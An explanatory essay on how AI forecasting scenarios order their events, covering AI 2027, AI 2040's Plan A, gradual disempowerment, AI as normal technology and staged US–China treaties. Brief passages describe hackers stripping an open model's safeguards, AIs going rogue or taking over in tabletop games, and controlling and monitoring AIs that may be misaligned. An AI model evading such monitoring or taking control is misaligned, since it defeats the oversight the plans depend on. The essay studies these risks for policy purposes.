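To select its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 factors to nine, including automated AI research, a treaty, and an escalating rivalry between the United States and China. It treated each factor as either happening or not, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Its researchers then removed those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.

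A list of yes-or-no answers can specify that a treaty and automated research both happen, but not which happens first. The researchers established the order by sorting factors into causes and effects, then drafting each story year by year. For example, they treated job loss as an effect because they thought it depended largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and public backlash as a cause because it could make a treaty more likely. Job loss is therefore not one of the factors that generate the scenarios, even though it could plausibly cause the backlash.

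Scenarios differ in what sets the pace of change. In Plateau, developers run short of good training data and then of investors. In early 2027 a leading company tries one last enormous training run. If it disappoints, AI companies lose funding, the technology spreads slowly, and most people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, another company publishes a similarly capable model for anybody to download. A research collective breaks through its safeguards, and unrestricted versions begin to circulate online. Hackers use them for a wave of attacks. Governments respond in 2028 by banning the open publication of large models, too late to recall the one already published.

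The centre's evidence is published research on AI trends, such as estimates of how far power and chip supplies will allow training runs to grow, and comments from 20 experts. The experts' comments changed some of the causal links. For example, the researchers had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but the feedback persuaded them that a long standoff was also plausible, so that scenario now has one ending of each kind. They decided not to give probabilities, so readers can learn what might follow if a training run fails, but not how likely it is to fail or succeed.

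### Changes with no single first step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the economy, culture and the state changing together, whereas both approaches so far have a clear leading step. The paper argues that these systems serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people as workers, consumers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In its scenario, people lose influence as AI takes over those roles, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

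Competition sets the pace of change. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human administrators may fall behind its rivals. Change in one system then speeds up change in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Some effects may come before the automation that seems to cause them. If people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, and the resulting skills shortage gives employers another reason to automate.

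A government could share AI's profits by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens would then rely for their income on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's welfare would rest on the state remaining responsive to them. Citizens would presumably get better terms if they negotiated the scheme while their labour was still valuable, so its timing could matter as much as its size.

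The evidence comes mainly from history. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens, and to the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. These cases make individual links believable, but they are weaker evidence that the links will keep reinforcing each other. Many governments did eventually tax and restrict tobacco heavily. Kulveit and colleagues also note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. This shows how much the economy has depended on workers, but also that extensive earlier automation did not end that dependence.

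The social changes in these gradual scenarios have no fixed order among themselves, but they all depend on AI improving first, because people can lose their roles to AI only if it keeps getting better at them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### Slow adoption between invention and effect

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a transformative AI would take decades to have its main effects, as electricity did. Their argument implies an order of events, though it isn't a dated scenario. Narayanan illustrates this order with software in a set of slides based on the essay and also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. A new method, such as a language model, comes first, followed by a product built on it, such as an AI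 code editor. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. People adapt what they do to the technology only after that.

Each stage has its own speed limit. As Ajeya Cotra puts the argument in a conversation with Narayanan (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*), developers have to test a self-driving car in real traffic to find out where it fails, and people may not want to be on the road while it learns. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many such limits lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. This directly challenges *AI 2027*, where self-improvement drives the other changes.

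Narayanan and Kapoor offer several kinds of evidence:

- They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old.
- A tool for predicting sepsis performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.
- In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

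The AI Futures Project replies that these examples describe the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. More importantly, *AI 2027* requires only AI companies, the government and the military to adopt the technology quickly in its early steps. AI companies face little regulation and know their own products well.

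This answer is convincing for the step from coding agents to faster AI research, but less so for factories and robots, where the AI Futures Project itself acknowledges greater obstacles. A doctor can also ask a chatbot for a second opinion without changing how the hospital works.

The two teams later found they agreed about more than their readers assumed. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues from both teams expect adoption to stay gradual until AI can do virtually everything that top humans can. They also agree that if developers built and deployed such AI within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. Kokotajlo's team thinks automated research could produce it quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think developing it would require long interaction with the outside world, in which case slow adoption would delay the invention as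 well as its effects.

### How a forward path can drift

A path can go wrong even if every step looks reasonable when the writer adds it. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have had more such surprises. Some of its tabletop exercises included an invasion of Taiwan, for instance, but the story up to the October vote does not.

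A scenario's early assumptions also affect how it ends. *AI 2027* has one American company clearly in the lead. By the start of 2026 this looked doubtful, and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead has two competitors only a month behind the leader. There, a 6–4 vote by one company's committee could hardly settle whether development continues, since the other two companies could carry on.

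Scenario writers can easily overlook delays that come from outside the story. Kokotajlo's team allowed for delays inside OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster, partly because the experiments need scarce computing power. But nothing OpenBrain does would lead a writer to think of a recession or a long court case. Listing factors before starting the story can help writers consider such events. The Centre for Future Generations' longer list included a global economic crisis and a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply.

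Kokotajlo accepts that the exact sequence in *AI 2027* is extremely unlikely, but the team argues that errors are easier to find in concrete claims than in vague ones. Writing out the whole picture helps the writers see gaps and connections, and dated predictions let others check later who was right. The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Its scenario contest drew a disappointing response of about 15 entries, most of them poor by Kokotajlo's account.

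The defence has some support. In July 2025 the team pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half, and in December it corrected a mistake in a published graph. Both changes corrected numbers, but errors in the causal links are harder to find. If China never steals a leading model, nobody will learn whether a theft would have brought the White House into the company or made its leaders less willing to slow down.

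## How do scenario writers work backward from a goal?

Scenario writers can also choose the ending first, then ask what would have to happen just before it, and what before that, until they reach something somebody could do now. The Canadian researcher John Robinson proposed the name "backcasting" for this method in *Energy backcasting* (1982), when energy planners mostly forecast demand and then looked for ways to meet it. He suggested starting from an energy system people would want, then working out whether it was physically possible and which policies could lead to it.

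In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson turned the idea into a procedure. The analyst first settles the purpose of the study and translates it into targets for a particular year. Next, the analyst describes the present system and lists the outside factors the study takes as given, such as population growth. The analyst then builds a path from the present to the target year and examines its effects on the economy, society and the environment. If the effects are unacceptable, or the parts of the path don't fit together, the analyst changes the path or the targets and tries again.

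Suppose a government wants no petrol cars on its roads by 2050. If cars last about 15 years, dealers have to sell the last new one by 2035. Drivers are unlikely to accept that unless they can charge an electric car almost anywhere, so the charging network has to be ready by then. If the network takes eight years to build, construction has to start by 2027. Working backward gives the latest possible date for each step, whereas working forward gives the expected date. If a latest possible date has already passed, the government has to speed something up or give up the target.

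In *Essence of backcasting* (1996), Karl Dreborg argues that backcasting, or working backward from a goal, suits complex problems that call for major change. It is especially useful where present trends are part of the problem, because a forecast would mostly extend those trends. The period also has to be long enough for deliberate choices to make a difference. Dreborg sees backcasting mainly as a way to discover options. It can show what a goal requires, but not whether anyone will act on it.

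The AI Futures Project's view of AI fits most of Dreborg's description. The project expects the present race to end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so a scenario that extended current trends would be useless as a plan. The time available fits less well, because the decisive step in *AI 2040* comes only three years after publication.

### What *AI 2040* stipulates

*AI 2040* has chapters for successive years, but its writers built it around an outcome they want, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a slowdown long enough to make it safe. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The scenario branches in 2029, when the United States chooses how to respond to the race. Plan A, the recommended choice, is a slowdown that the United States and China can both verify. The alternatives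 include Plan D, in which the race continues, and Plan S, an indefinite halt.

In Astral Codex Ten's account, the writers make America wise "by narrative fiat" but have everyone else behave naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that is in their interest. They therefore stipulate that America offers an agreement, and predict that China would accept it.

Every effect that Plan A predicts depends on the United States continuing to act wisely well after the offer. The plan runs through three presidential terms, and its later steps need good decisions from Congress and regulators. The AI Futures Project describes the implementation as imperfect and "only in the nick of time", but in its scenario the United States never chooses to abandon the plan.

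### The order of Plan A

The order is easiest to understand from the end. Superintelligence is safe in 2040 only if researchers have solved alignment, which means getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people intend. That takes years of work, much of it by AIs about as capable as the best human experts. People can rely on such AIs for this work only if developers stop making them more capable in the meantime. The halt will last only if no rival can carry on in secret, so the United States and China must each be able to see what the other is doing with its chips. Neither will allow that without an agreement, and the American government will not propose one until it is alarmed.

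The dates below largely follow the chapter-by-chapter guide by Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*.

| Date | Step | Barrier it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Alarming incidents; AI becomes the biggest issue in the presidential election | American reluctance to restrict AI |
| Before the agreement | Crash programme on verification | Missing technology |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to slow down | Fear that a rival will race ahead |
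| 2029 | Companies declare their chips; new training stops | Distrust, and lack of time to write rules |
| 2030 | AI research becomes public; regulated training resumes | Secrecy about dangerous work |
| 2032–33 | Americans start to receive a citizen's dividend | Opposition from people losing their jobs |
| 2035 | AI capability stops rising at about top-expert level | Lack of time and skilled labour for alignment research |
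| 2035–39 | Alignment research and reliable lie detection | Ignorance of which AIs people can trust |
| 2040 | Careful growth toward superintelligence resumes | |

Alarm comes first, but it lowers only one barrier. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that makes little difference. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and a string of incidents has persuaded the government that events are out of control. Analysts keep warning, however, that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone. On the scenario's logic, more incidents would not remove that objection, so the next step has to involve China. (The team has since suggested that domestic regulation might come first.)

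### How the writers found a missing step

An early draft of the plan lacked the crash programme on verification. The writers added it after applying what they call scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which a policy makes the world better and seeing where it stops being plausible. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains how this changed the plan.

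The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They noticed that a robust agreement would be much more difficult without verification technology, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The change also affected their real-world recommendations. By September 2026, their one-page summary for policymakers listed verification research among the steps to take soon.

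This is a small example of backcasting, which means working out from a later step what has to come before it. It also sets a deadline for Plan A's agreement. In Plan D, AI automates coding in early 2030, and superintelligence follows about a year later. If the agreement has to come before automated coding, it has to be reached by the end of 2029.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. In Plan A, training resumes in January 2030, so two years of work would have to start by January 2028, a year before the winner of the 2028 election takes office. Work begun by the new president in January 2029 would be ready in time only if it took one year. An earlier government or private researchers could begin it, but then some of the preparation for Plan A would have to happen before the plan's assumed wise president takes office.

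A delay would not necessarily ruin the plan, since the first year relies on cruder methods. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare major purchases and sales, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. The first companies to declare are those that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. Within a year, the requirement extends to anyone holding 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Investigators cannot trace about 1% of sales at first. They find half of the missing chips with the help of satellite images, and both governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

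Developers can still run existing models during the pause. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training new models. The pause stops the race while the two governments work out permanent rules, and checking for new training requires much less insight into AI research than judging whether a particular training run is safe.

The amount of hidden compute remains uncertain. Locating 98.5% of chips would leave 1.5% missing, while Hamamoto reports that in the main scenario each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, 1% is 2.8 million, which is still a large amount. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme with 1.5% of the world's compute would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so a longer slowdown needs better verification than a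 short one.

### Does every actor follow its incentives?

A country that signs an agreement may still look for a way out of it. Scenario scrutiny tests for this with the question "Is the world in equilibrium?" The writer checks whether each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. People do not always act in their own interest, because they may be ignorant or fail to coordinate, but the AI Futures Project asks writers to state the reason when an actor passes up an advantage.

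A simple calculation shows why the test makes verification so important. Let G be what a state gains from successful cheating, L what it loses if the other side finds out, and p the chance of that happening. A state can expect to gain from cheating if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. If G is twice L, that is true whenever p is below two-thirds. With inspectors who would catch 40% of violations, each state should expect the other to cheat, and neither has much reason to sign. With equipment that would catch 90%, a state should expect to lose by cheating. The numbers are invented, but they show how a technology can change what two governments are willing to promise, even if they trust each other no more than before.

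Plan A passes the test reasonably well on China's reasons for signing. Chinese leaders share American worries about unrest, job losses and loss of control over AI. China is also behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and its leaders fear what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. The last two reasons depend on the United States having a clear lead. If China had nearly caught up by 2029, it would have less to gain from a tie.

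From 2032 the participating countries limit their production of robots as well as compute. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review on the forum LessWrong, calls the robot limit the hardest part to negotiate. The reviewer sees no obvious rule that both China and the United States would accept, and expects disputes even about what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the original agreement and returning to them a year or two later. This would make the agreement easier to sign, but would postpone the argument until both countries had more money at stake.

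A reader who commented on *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* raised the more basic problem that leaders can act from ego or whim, citing American tariffs and export controls as examples. The test can handle a vain president if the writer describes one, but it is much less useful if the writer has no idea what that president wants.

### Public research and reversible growth

In 2030 the countries in the agreement, by then most of the world, allow training to resume under shared rules. The United States and China both cap AI capability and raise the cap at the same rate. Companies must publish almost all their research, including how they train their models, but conversations with customers stay private.

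Making research public lowers several barriers to safe scaling. Outside experts can spot dangerous methods, which gives regulators better evidence than a company's assurances. *Total research transparency would be nice* states this benefit in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Publication also weakens the motive to race for better algorithms, because a company can't keep its discoveries to itself. Dozens of other companies can catch up, which makes it harder for one company or government to dominate. The agreement has to come first, because a company that published everything while its rivals kept their secrets would fall behind.

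Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last". That would reverse the order in *AI 2027* and give voters and politicians direct experience of AI before AI research was automated.

Companies have strong reasons to do the opposite, so Kokotajlo proposes limiting the compute they can use for research. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, he cited estimates that leading companies devote around half their compute to AI research and development, and suggested reducing that to about 10%. The rest could serve customers or support safety work. But more compute for customers could cause job losses sooner, perhaps before the government has any new way to support people.

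Scaling also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, which the earlier steps do not address. By the mid-2030s the world has far more chips than in 2029. Kokotajlo says a new race might then start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as the old one, and would be correspondingly faster. The writers therefore added a step to make the others reversible. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival's forces can reach them. If the agreement fails, each owner destroys its chips before the other side can seize them. The writers call this mutually assured compute destruction.

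It is unclear whether this would be stable. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that because the data centres are valuable and vulnerable, one side might be tempted to strike first, or might destroy them in a false alarm. Friedman adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their role as sovereign states. In the scenario, both hosts receive payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy, so they have a motive to take part. Writers applying the incentives test should also ask whether these benefits would compensate the hosts for becoming military targets.

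### The dividend and the will to pay it

Limits on compute and robots also produce revenue. Countries cap growth at fourfold a year, and companies bid for permits. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs around $200,000. Most of the money from robot and compute permits goes to American adults as a citizen's dividend.

The dividend has changed since publication. In Astral Codex Ten's launch-day summary, it started at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reached $1.6 million in 2035. In the version that Hamamoto checked in October 2026, it starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. People outside America receive on average $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. The writers call the difference between Americans and others a concession to political reality and do not defend it as fair.

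The starting figure is arithmetically possible. Eighty million permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or roughly $60,000 for each of about 270 million American adults. But $16 trillion is about half of today's American GDP, and companies would pay it only if robots were extraordinarily profitable. In the scenario, real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth in a single year.

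Slower growth would shrink the dividend, but it might also slow job losses. AI could still replace many office workers before there were enough robots to make permits valuable, which would leave a period of high unemployment and little revenue.

In the scenario, the dividend starts before most work disappears. AIs and robots do about 20% of all labour by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. Hamamoto has the employment rate falling from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, while Rodriguez and Cox put it at 8% in 2036–37. People already receiving a dividend would find these losses easier to bear, which would reduce pressure to abandon the plan. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks this protection may come too late. Without regulation, the reviewer's median date for a large employment shock is 2031, and political pressure for something like a robot cap would start before then.

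Legislators would also have to pass these reforms, and they could refuse a dividend even if wealth from AI made it affordable. Astral Codex Ten explains that the writers rely on AI forecasting tools to create the political will. In the scenario, voters, politicians and journalists use a range of AI advisers to see where different policies would lead. If people trust those advisers, the advisers can argue convincingly that a dividend would work and that doing nothing would leave most people poor.

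The barrier in this case is disagreement about consequences, which better forecasts could certainly reduce. They would do less about conflicts of interest. A company that correctly predicts that a permit system will cost it billions has more reason to oppose it. Trust is also a problem, because an adviser that can persuade voters of the truth could probably persuade them of other things. The AI Futures Project proposes limits on AI persuasion, but its follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, concedes that these are not yet concrete and asks how regulators would distinguish helping people learn from convincing them that one is right.

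The timing is also awkward. In the scenario, companies come under pressure to train "truthseeking" AIs in 2033, a year after the caps and the first dividend in the current version. Simpler forecasting tools would exist earlier, but the first and perhaps hardest reforms would have to pass with less help from AI tools than later reforms would have.

### Why the halt comes in 2035

In Plan A, the world pauses AI training in 2029, resumes it in 2030, and then pauses increases in AI capability in 2035. Training resumes so that AIs can help with alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a billion AI researchers, as good as humans and thinking a hundred times faster, could plausibly solve it in a few years, provided that those AIs are honest.

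The proviso makes the link circular, because researchers need help from AIs they cannot yet fully trust to learn how to build AIs they can. The plan therefore relies at first on control, through secure data centres, close monitoring by people and other AIs, and constant attempts to find weaknesses. The writers believe these safeguards can work for AIs around the level of top experts but not for superintelligence, so capability has to stop rising between the two. The halt gives researchers time and keeps their AI assistants within the range where control might work.

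In the plan, reliable lie detection for AIs and humans arrives in 2037, and alignment becomes a science with standard procedures in 2038. Lie detection also strengthens the agreement, because a leader who refuses a test needs an excuse. But some earlier steps could have used it, including the deals the plan makes in 2035 with AIs that may be misaligned. The LessWrong reviewer asks why anyone should expect those AIs to keep their word two years before the detectors work.

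An earlier and longer halt, as in Plan S, would avoid building such capable AIs before researchers understand them. Hamamoto notes that the writers are sympathetic to this and think it might be better. They prefer Plan A because they expect any agreement to break down eventually, and by then a world that had halted AI development would have made less progress on safety. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the team considers breakdown a bigger and more underrated danger than secret projects. Secret projects and cheaper computing are also reasons against a very long delay, since computing power that once required a huge data centre may eventually fit in a university laboratory.

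The final date is therefore a compromise between how long alignment takes and how long the agreement can last. Kokotajlo says the halt can continue past that date if researchers have not solved alignment. In 2040 people first give trusted AIs control over a few critical functions, such as preventing a coup or a nuclear launch, while human governments still make ordinary policy. Astral Codex Ten admits that superintelligence follows soon afterward mainly for the sake of the story, and that waiting until 2100 would be acceptable if the AIs advised it.

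### The costs of so much detail

Readers can't tell from a story which details the argument depends on, or how confident the writers are in each. A reader of *AI 2040* could easily spend an hour disputing the year 2040 without realizing that the writers would happily change it. The AI Futures Project lists this among the drawbacks of scenario scrutiny. According to the follow-up post, for example, the January 2030 date for the restart does not matter, because the countries could stay paused until they were confident that nobody could steal their models. It matters somewhat more that they can eventually agree on whether theft is possible, because the plan stalls at that point if they never can.

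Detail can mislead the writers too. People tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily imagine it, and months of work on one future make it very easy to imagine. Writers may also gain confidence from the parts they have worked out while still confused about the parts they skipped. The project recommends outside reviewers, more scenarios with different starting conditions, and policies that would work in several of them. It also acknowledges that busy policymakers need a short list of ideas, which a long story doesn't provide.

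These drawbacks are acceptable if the exercise exposes problems that are hard to see in an abstract proposal. One of the project's examples is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. Such a law might prevent some risky products in *AI 2027*, but the threat of a lawsuit hardly matters by the time OpenBrain must choose between using a model it distrusts and losing its lead to China. The example shows that liability cannot be the main solution to a race, though it could still help with misuse of AI in a slower scenario. A supporter of the law who disagrees can say which part of the story is wrong.

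Passing scrutiny is still only a minimum requirement. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client should reject a firm that can't produce one, but would be foolish to hire a firm just because it can.

### Can a scenario test a change that it assumes?

Critics most doubt the political assumptions, which the writers exempted from scrutiny. Semafor's *View* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Friedman argues that technical clarity about chips and data centres has replaced political analysis. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked the writers to at least list their political assumptions.

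The objection is correct but limited. If a writer stipulates that a president makes a wise offer, the story is not evidence that a real president would. It also doesn't show what the president had to concede at home to make the offer, and those concessions might block later steps. For instance, a president who won over AI companies by promising to protect their trade secrets could not make all research public a year later. The LessWrong reviewer expects the leading companies to dislike the part of the plan that makes research public.

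The writers reply that they consider Plan A unlikely to happen but want to know whether it would work if a government tried it. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would produce a more compelling version. Scott Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten that politicians may look for a ready-made plan when a crisis comes, and that Plan A can serve as a minimum standard for judging their proposals.

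This is a fair defence of the part of the scenario that follows the offer. Planners often need to know whether a policy would work before they spend years trying to get it adopted, and imagining a president who makes the offer led to a real discovery, that the verification technology was missing. It is a weaker defence of the order as a whole, because the steps before 2029 depend on a change in American politics that the scenario mostly takes for granted. The follow-up post's author more or less accepts this, writing that the team knows much more about AI than about the politics of AI, and asking for research on how the Chinese Communist Party would view the deal and on variants that would be easier to adopt.

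The writers could also test the stipulation by weakening it. They could keep the 2029 agreement but have the president elected in 2032 let American companies hide their research again, then work out how everyone else's incentives would lead them to respond. China might retaliate by closing its own laboratories to inspectors, or decide that monitoring chips was enough. If the agreement survived, Plan A would require less wisdom from America than its writers assumed. If it collapsed, the plan would also need a way to bind later presidents.

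## Should an international AI agreement come first or be built up in stages?

Plan A puts an agreement between the United States and China ahead of nearly every other serious step, though Kokotajlo now wishes it hadn't. Whether an agreement should come first is the clearest current dispute about order in AI scenarios, because it divides people who otherwise want similar things. They all think some cooperation between the two countries is worthwhile, but they disagree about what could bring it about: a broad agreement as early as possible, a series of small steps, American rules that China is then invited to match, or planned stages that end in a treaty.

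### A broad agreement early

One argument for starting with a broad agreement is that a single country can achieve little alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. If these estimates are right, any strict domestic limit on AI will be short-lived unless the main rival accepts it too, so the agreement is close to a prerequisite for all later steps. Astral Codex Ten accordingly calls the joint regulatory regime the linchpin of Plan A.

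Both governments would need a reason to sign. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo gives reasons that do not depend on fear of losing control of AI. Whoever controls the first superintelligence could dominate everyone else, including people in their own country, so a president and a chief executive have reason to fear each other. A country about to be left far behind might also start a war to prevent that.

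The best argument for preparing a large agreement in advance is that political will may arrive all at once. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, most of which start a few months before AI automates AI research. In many of them, though not most, the United States and China suddenly agree to shut AI down, usually after an AI has gone rogue and usually too late. If real governments behave this way, a hotline would be a poor use of that political will. Like all such games, these are weak evidence about real governments. But the project also ran about ten games in which the two countries had informally agreed at the start to try something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. Roughly two still ended in an AI takeover after the players limited compute without making research public, made little progress on alignment, and then saw a new administration lift the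 limits.

The first step needs both governments to be alarmed at the same time, and each to know where its own chips are. Kokotajlo says it doesn't need new technology. Inspectors could visit every large data centre and confirm that the chips are cold and switched off, although the chips would do no useful work until monitoring equipment was ready. Missing chips are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the Chinese government can't find them, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them, and the deal could fail even though both sides want it.

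An agreement would reduce the fear that a rival will race ahead, but it could stall over who is already ahead. China would have less reason to sign if the American lead were shrinking, though Kokotajlo accepts that the United States has less reason to sign when its lead is large. He guesses that Chinese leaders currently believe time is on their side, but that the United States is more likely to refuse in the end. According to 80,000 Hours, the scenario's writers put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

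### Small steps first

Friedman thinks a shared interest in controlling AI is not enough to make the United States and China accept an early agreement. Both may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sees the best research, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

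This is a stronger objection than the familiar one about trust, because inspections do not answer it. Suppose the United States insists on staying nine months ahead, and three of those months are insurance against Chinese cheating. China will accept an American lead of four months at most. Perfect inspections would make the insurance unnecessary and bring the American demand down to six months. The two sides would still be two months apart, and better sensors could not close the gap. One of them would have to offer something else that the other wanted. (The numbers are invented.)

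Friedman also doubts that either state could carry out its side of the agreement. China is good at directing firms and mobilising industry but badly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure about military work. America has stronger legal institutions, but private companies own its laboratories, Congress controls spending and the Senate must consent to treaties. Friedman thinks Plan A assumes that each country has the strengths of both. He also does not accept that more information would necessarily persuade China, since its leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

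He would begin with measures such as these:

- advance notice of certain activities, given by both sides
- managed access to declared civilian data centres
- common tests for specific catastrophic capabilities
- crisis hotlines and human control over the use of nuclear weapons
- relief from export controls, on conditions

Later obligations would also start narrow, with limited inspections, concessions that either side could take back, outside help to settle disputes, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Plan A would be a possible but distant endpoint.

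The first step may need only one topic on which both governments gain immediately. Taking that step lowers distrust and gives officials some practice in working together. It also lets the two sides make smaller trades while who leads is still unsettled.

A staged approach could stall because its steps are too small. Giving notice of a training run does not slow it down, and Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Governments that had set up a hotline and a joint testing programme by then might communicate well but still have done nothing to stop the race. The easy measures could also run out. If governments start with all the measures that weaken neither side's position, they will still have to argue about relative power afterwards, perhaps with much more at stake.

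### Domestic rules first

After feedback from several people, Kokotajlo would now have the United States regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it and offer concessions in return. He credits the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the criticism that domestic politics may drive AI policy more than rivalry does. Plan A had accepted that America could not regulate until China did, even though a large part of the American public already wants regulation whatever other countries do. On 3 August he told Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* that he regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China.

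He gives two main reasons. The first is that a government that has already made sacrifices at home is more believable when it asks a rival to do the same than one that arrives at a summit while still racing. The second is that domestic rules can start sooner. In Plan A, the agreement is signed in 2029, after Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research, and a breakthrough during the negotiations could make them pointless.

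He suggests starting with the limit on research compute that he later proposed to the Senate subcommittee. In July he proposed a milder version, with 20% of compute for research and training. He thinks a government with little expertise could enforce this, because it would only have to check what kind of work a data centre is doing. He expects progress to slow by 25% or 50%.

That range fits another of his estimates. He told Lawfare that a tenfold cut in compute would make research roughly three times slower. Cutting the share from roughly half today to 20% is a 2.5-fold reduction. On the same curve, that would slow research by a factor of about 1.5 (2.5^(log₁₀3) ≈ 1.5), to roughly two-thirds of its former speed.

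The obvious worry is that China catches up. Kokotajlo expects it to gain only a little, because Chinese companies copy American ideas, benefit from leaks and train their models on the outputs of American ones. He suggests that slowing American AI is the most effective way to slow Chinese AI. The whole order depends on whether he is right. If he is, a unilateral pause could last longer than the six months Scher and colleagues allow, because China would slow down too. But copying probably explains how China stays close behind better than it predicts what Chinese companies would do with less to copy, because they have capable researchers of their own.

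Domestic rules need a majority in Congress or a president with enough legal authority, but not China's consent. They also make an international agreement easier to reach by reducing China's doubt that America is serious and giving the American government experience in supervising AI companies. Industry support may be easier to win than it was. Kokotajlo was encouraged when about 1,000 employees signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown with other countries, and when OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it.

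This order could stall if China benefits from the American slowdown but declines to join it. Once America has already slowed down, China also has less reason to offer anything in return. Congress could reduce this problem by making part of the rule expire unless China adopts something similar within, say, two years. That would restore America's bargaining power, though companies could then lobby to let that part expire on schedule.

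### A planned staircase

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and published it in November 2025. The treaty itself is stricter than Plan A. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval for those above 10²² and moves every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. It also forbids research that advances toward superintelligence. Because no government is ready to sign such a thing, an appendix describes how countries might reach it in six stages:

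1. **Foundation.** The American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks. Both countries begin tracking chips and researching verification.
2. **Transparency.** Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before major training runs.
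3. **Commitments.** The two governments lead negotiations on limits to training, chips and research, and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. **Institutions.** The full agreement takes effect.
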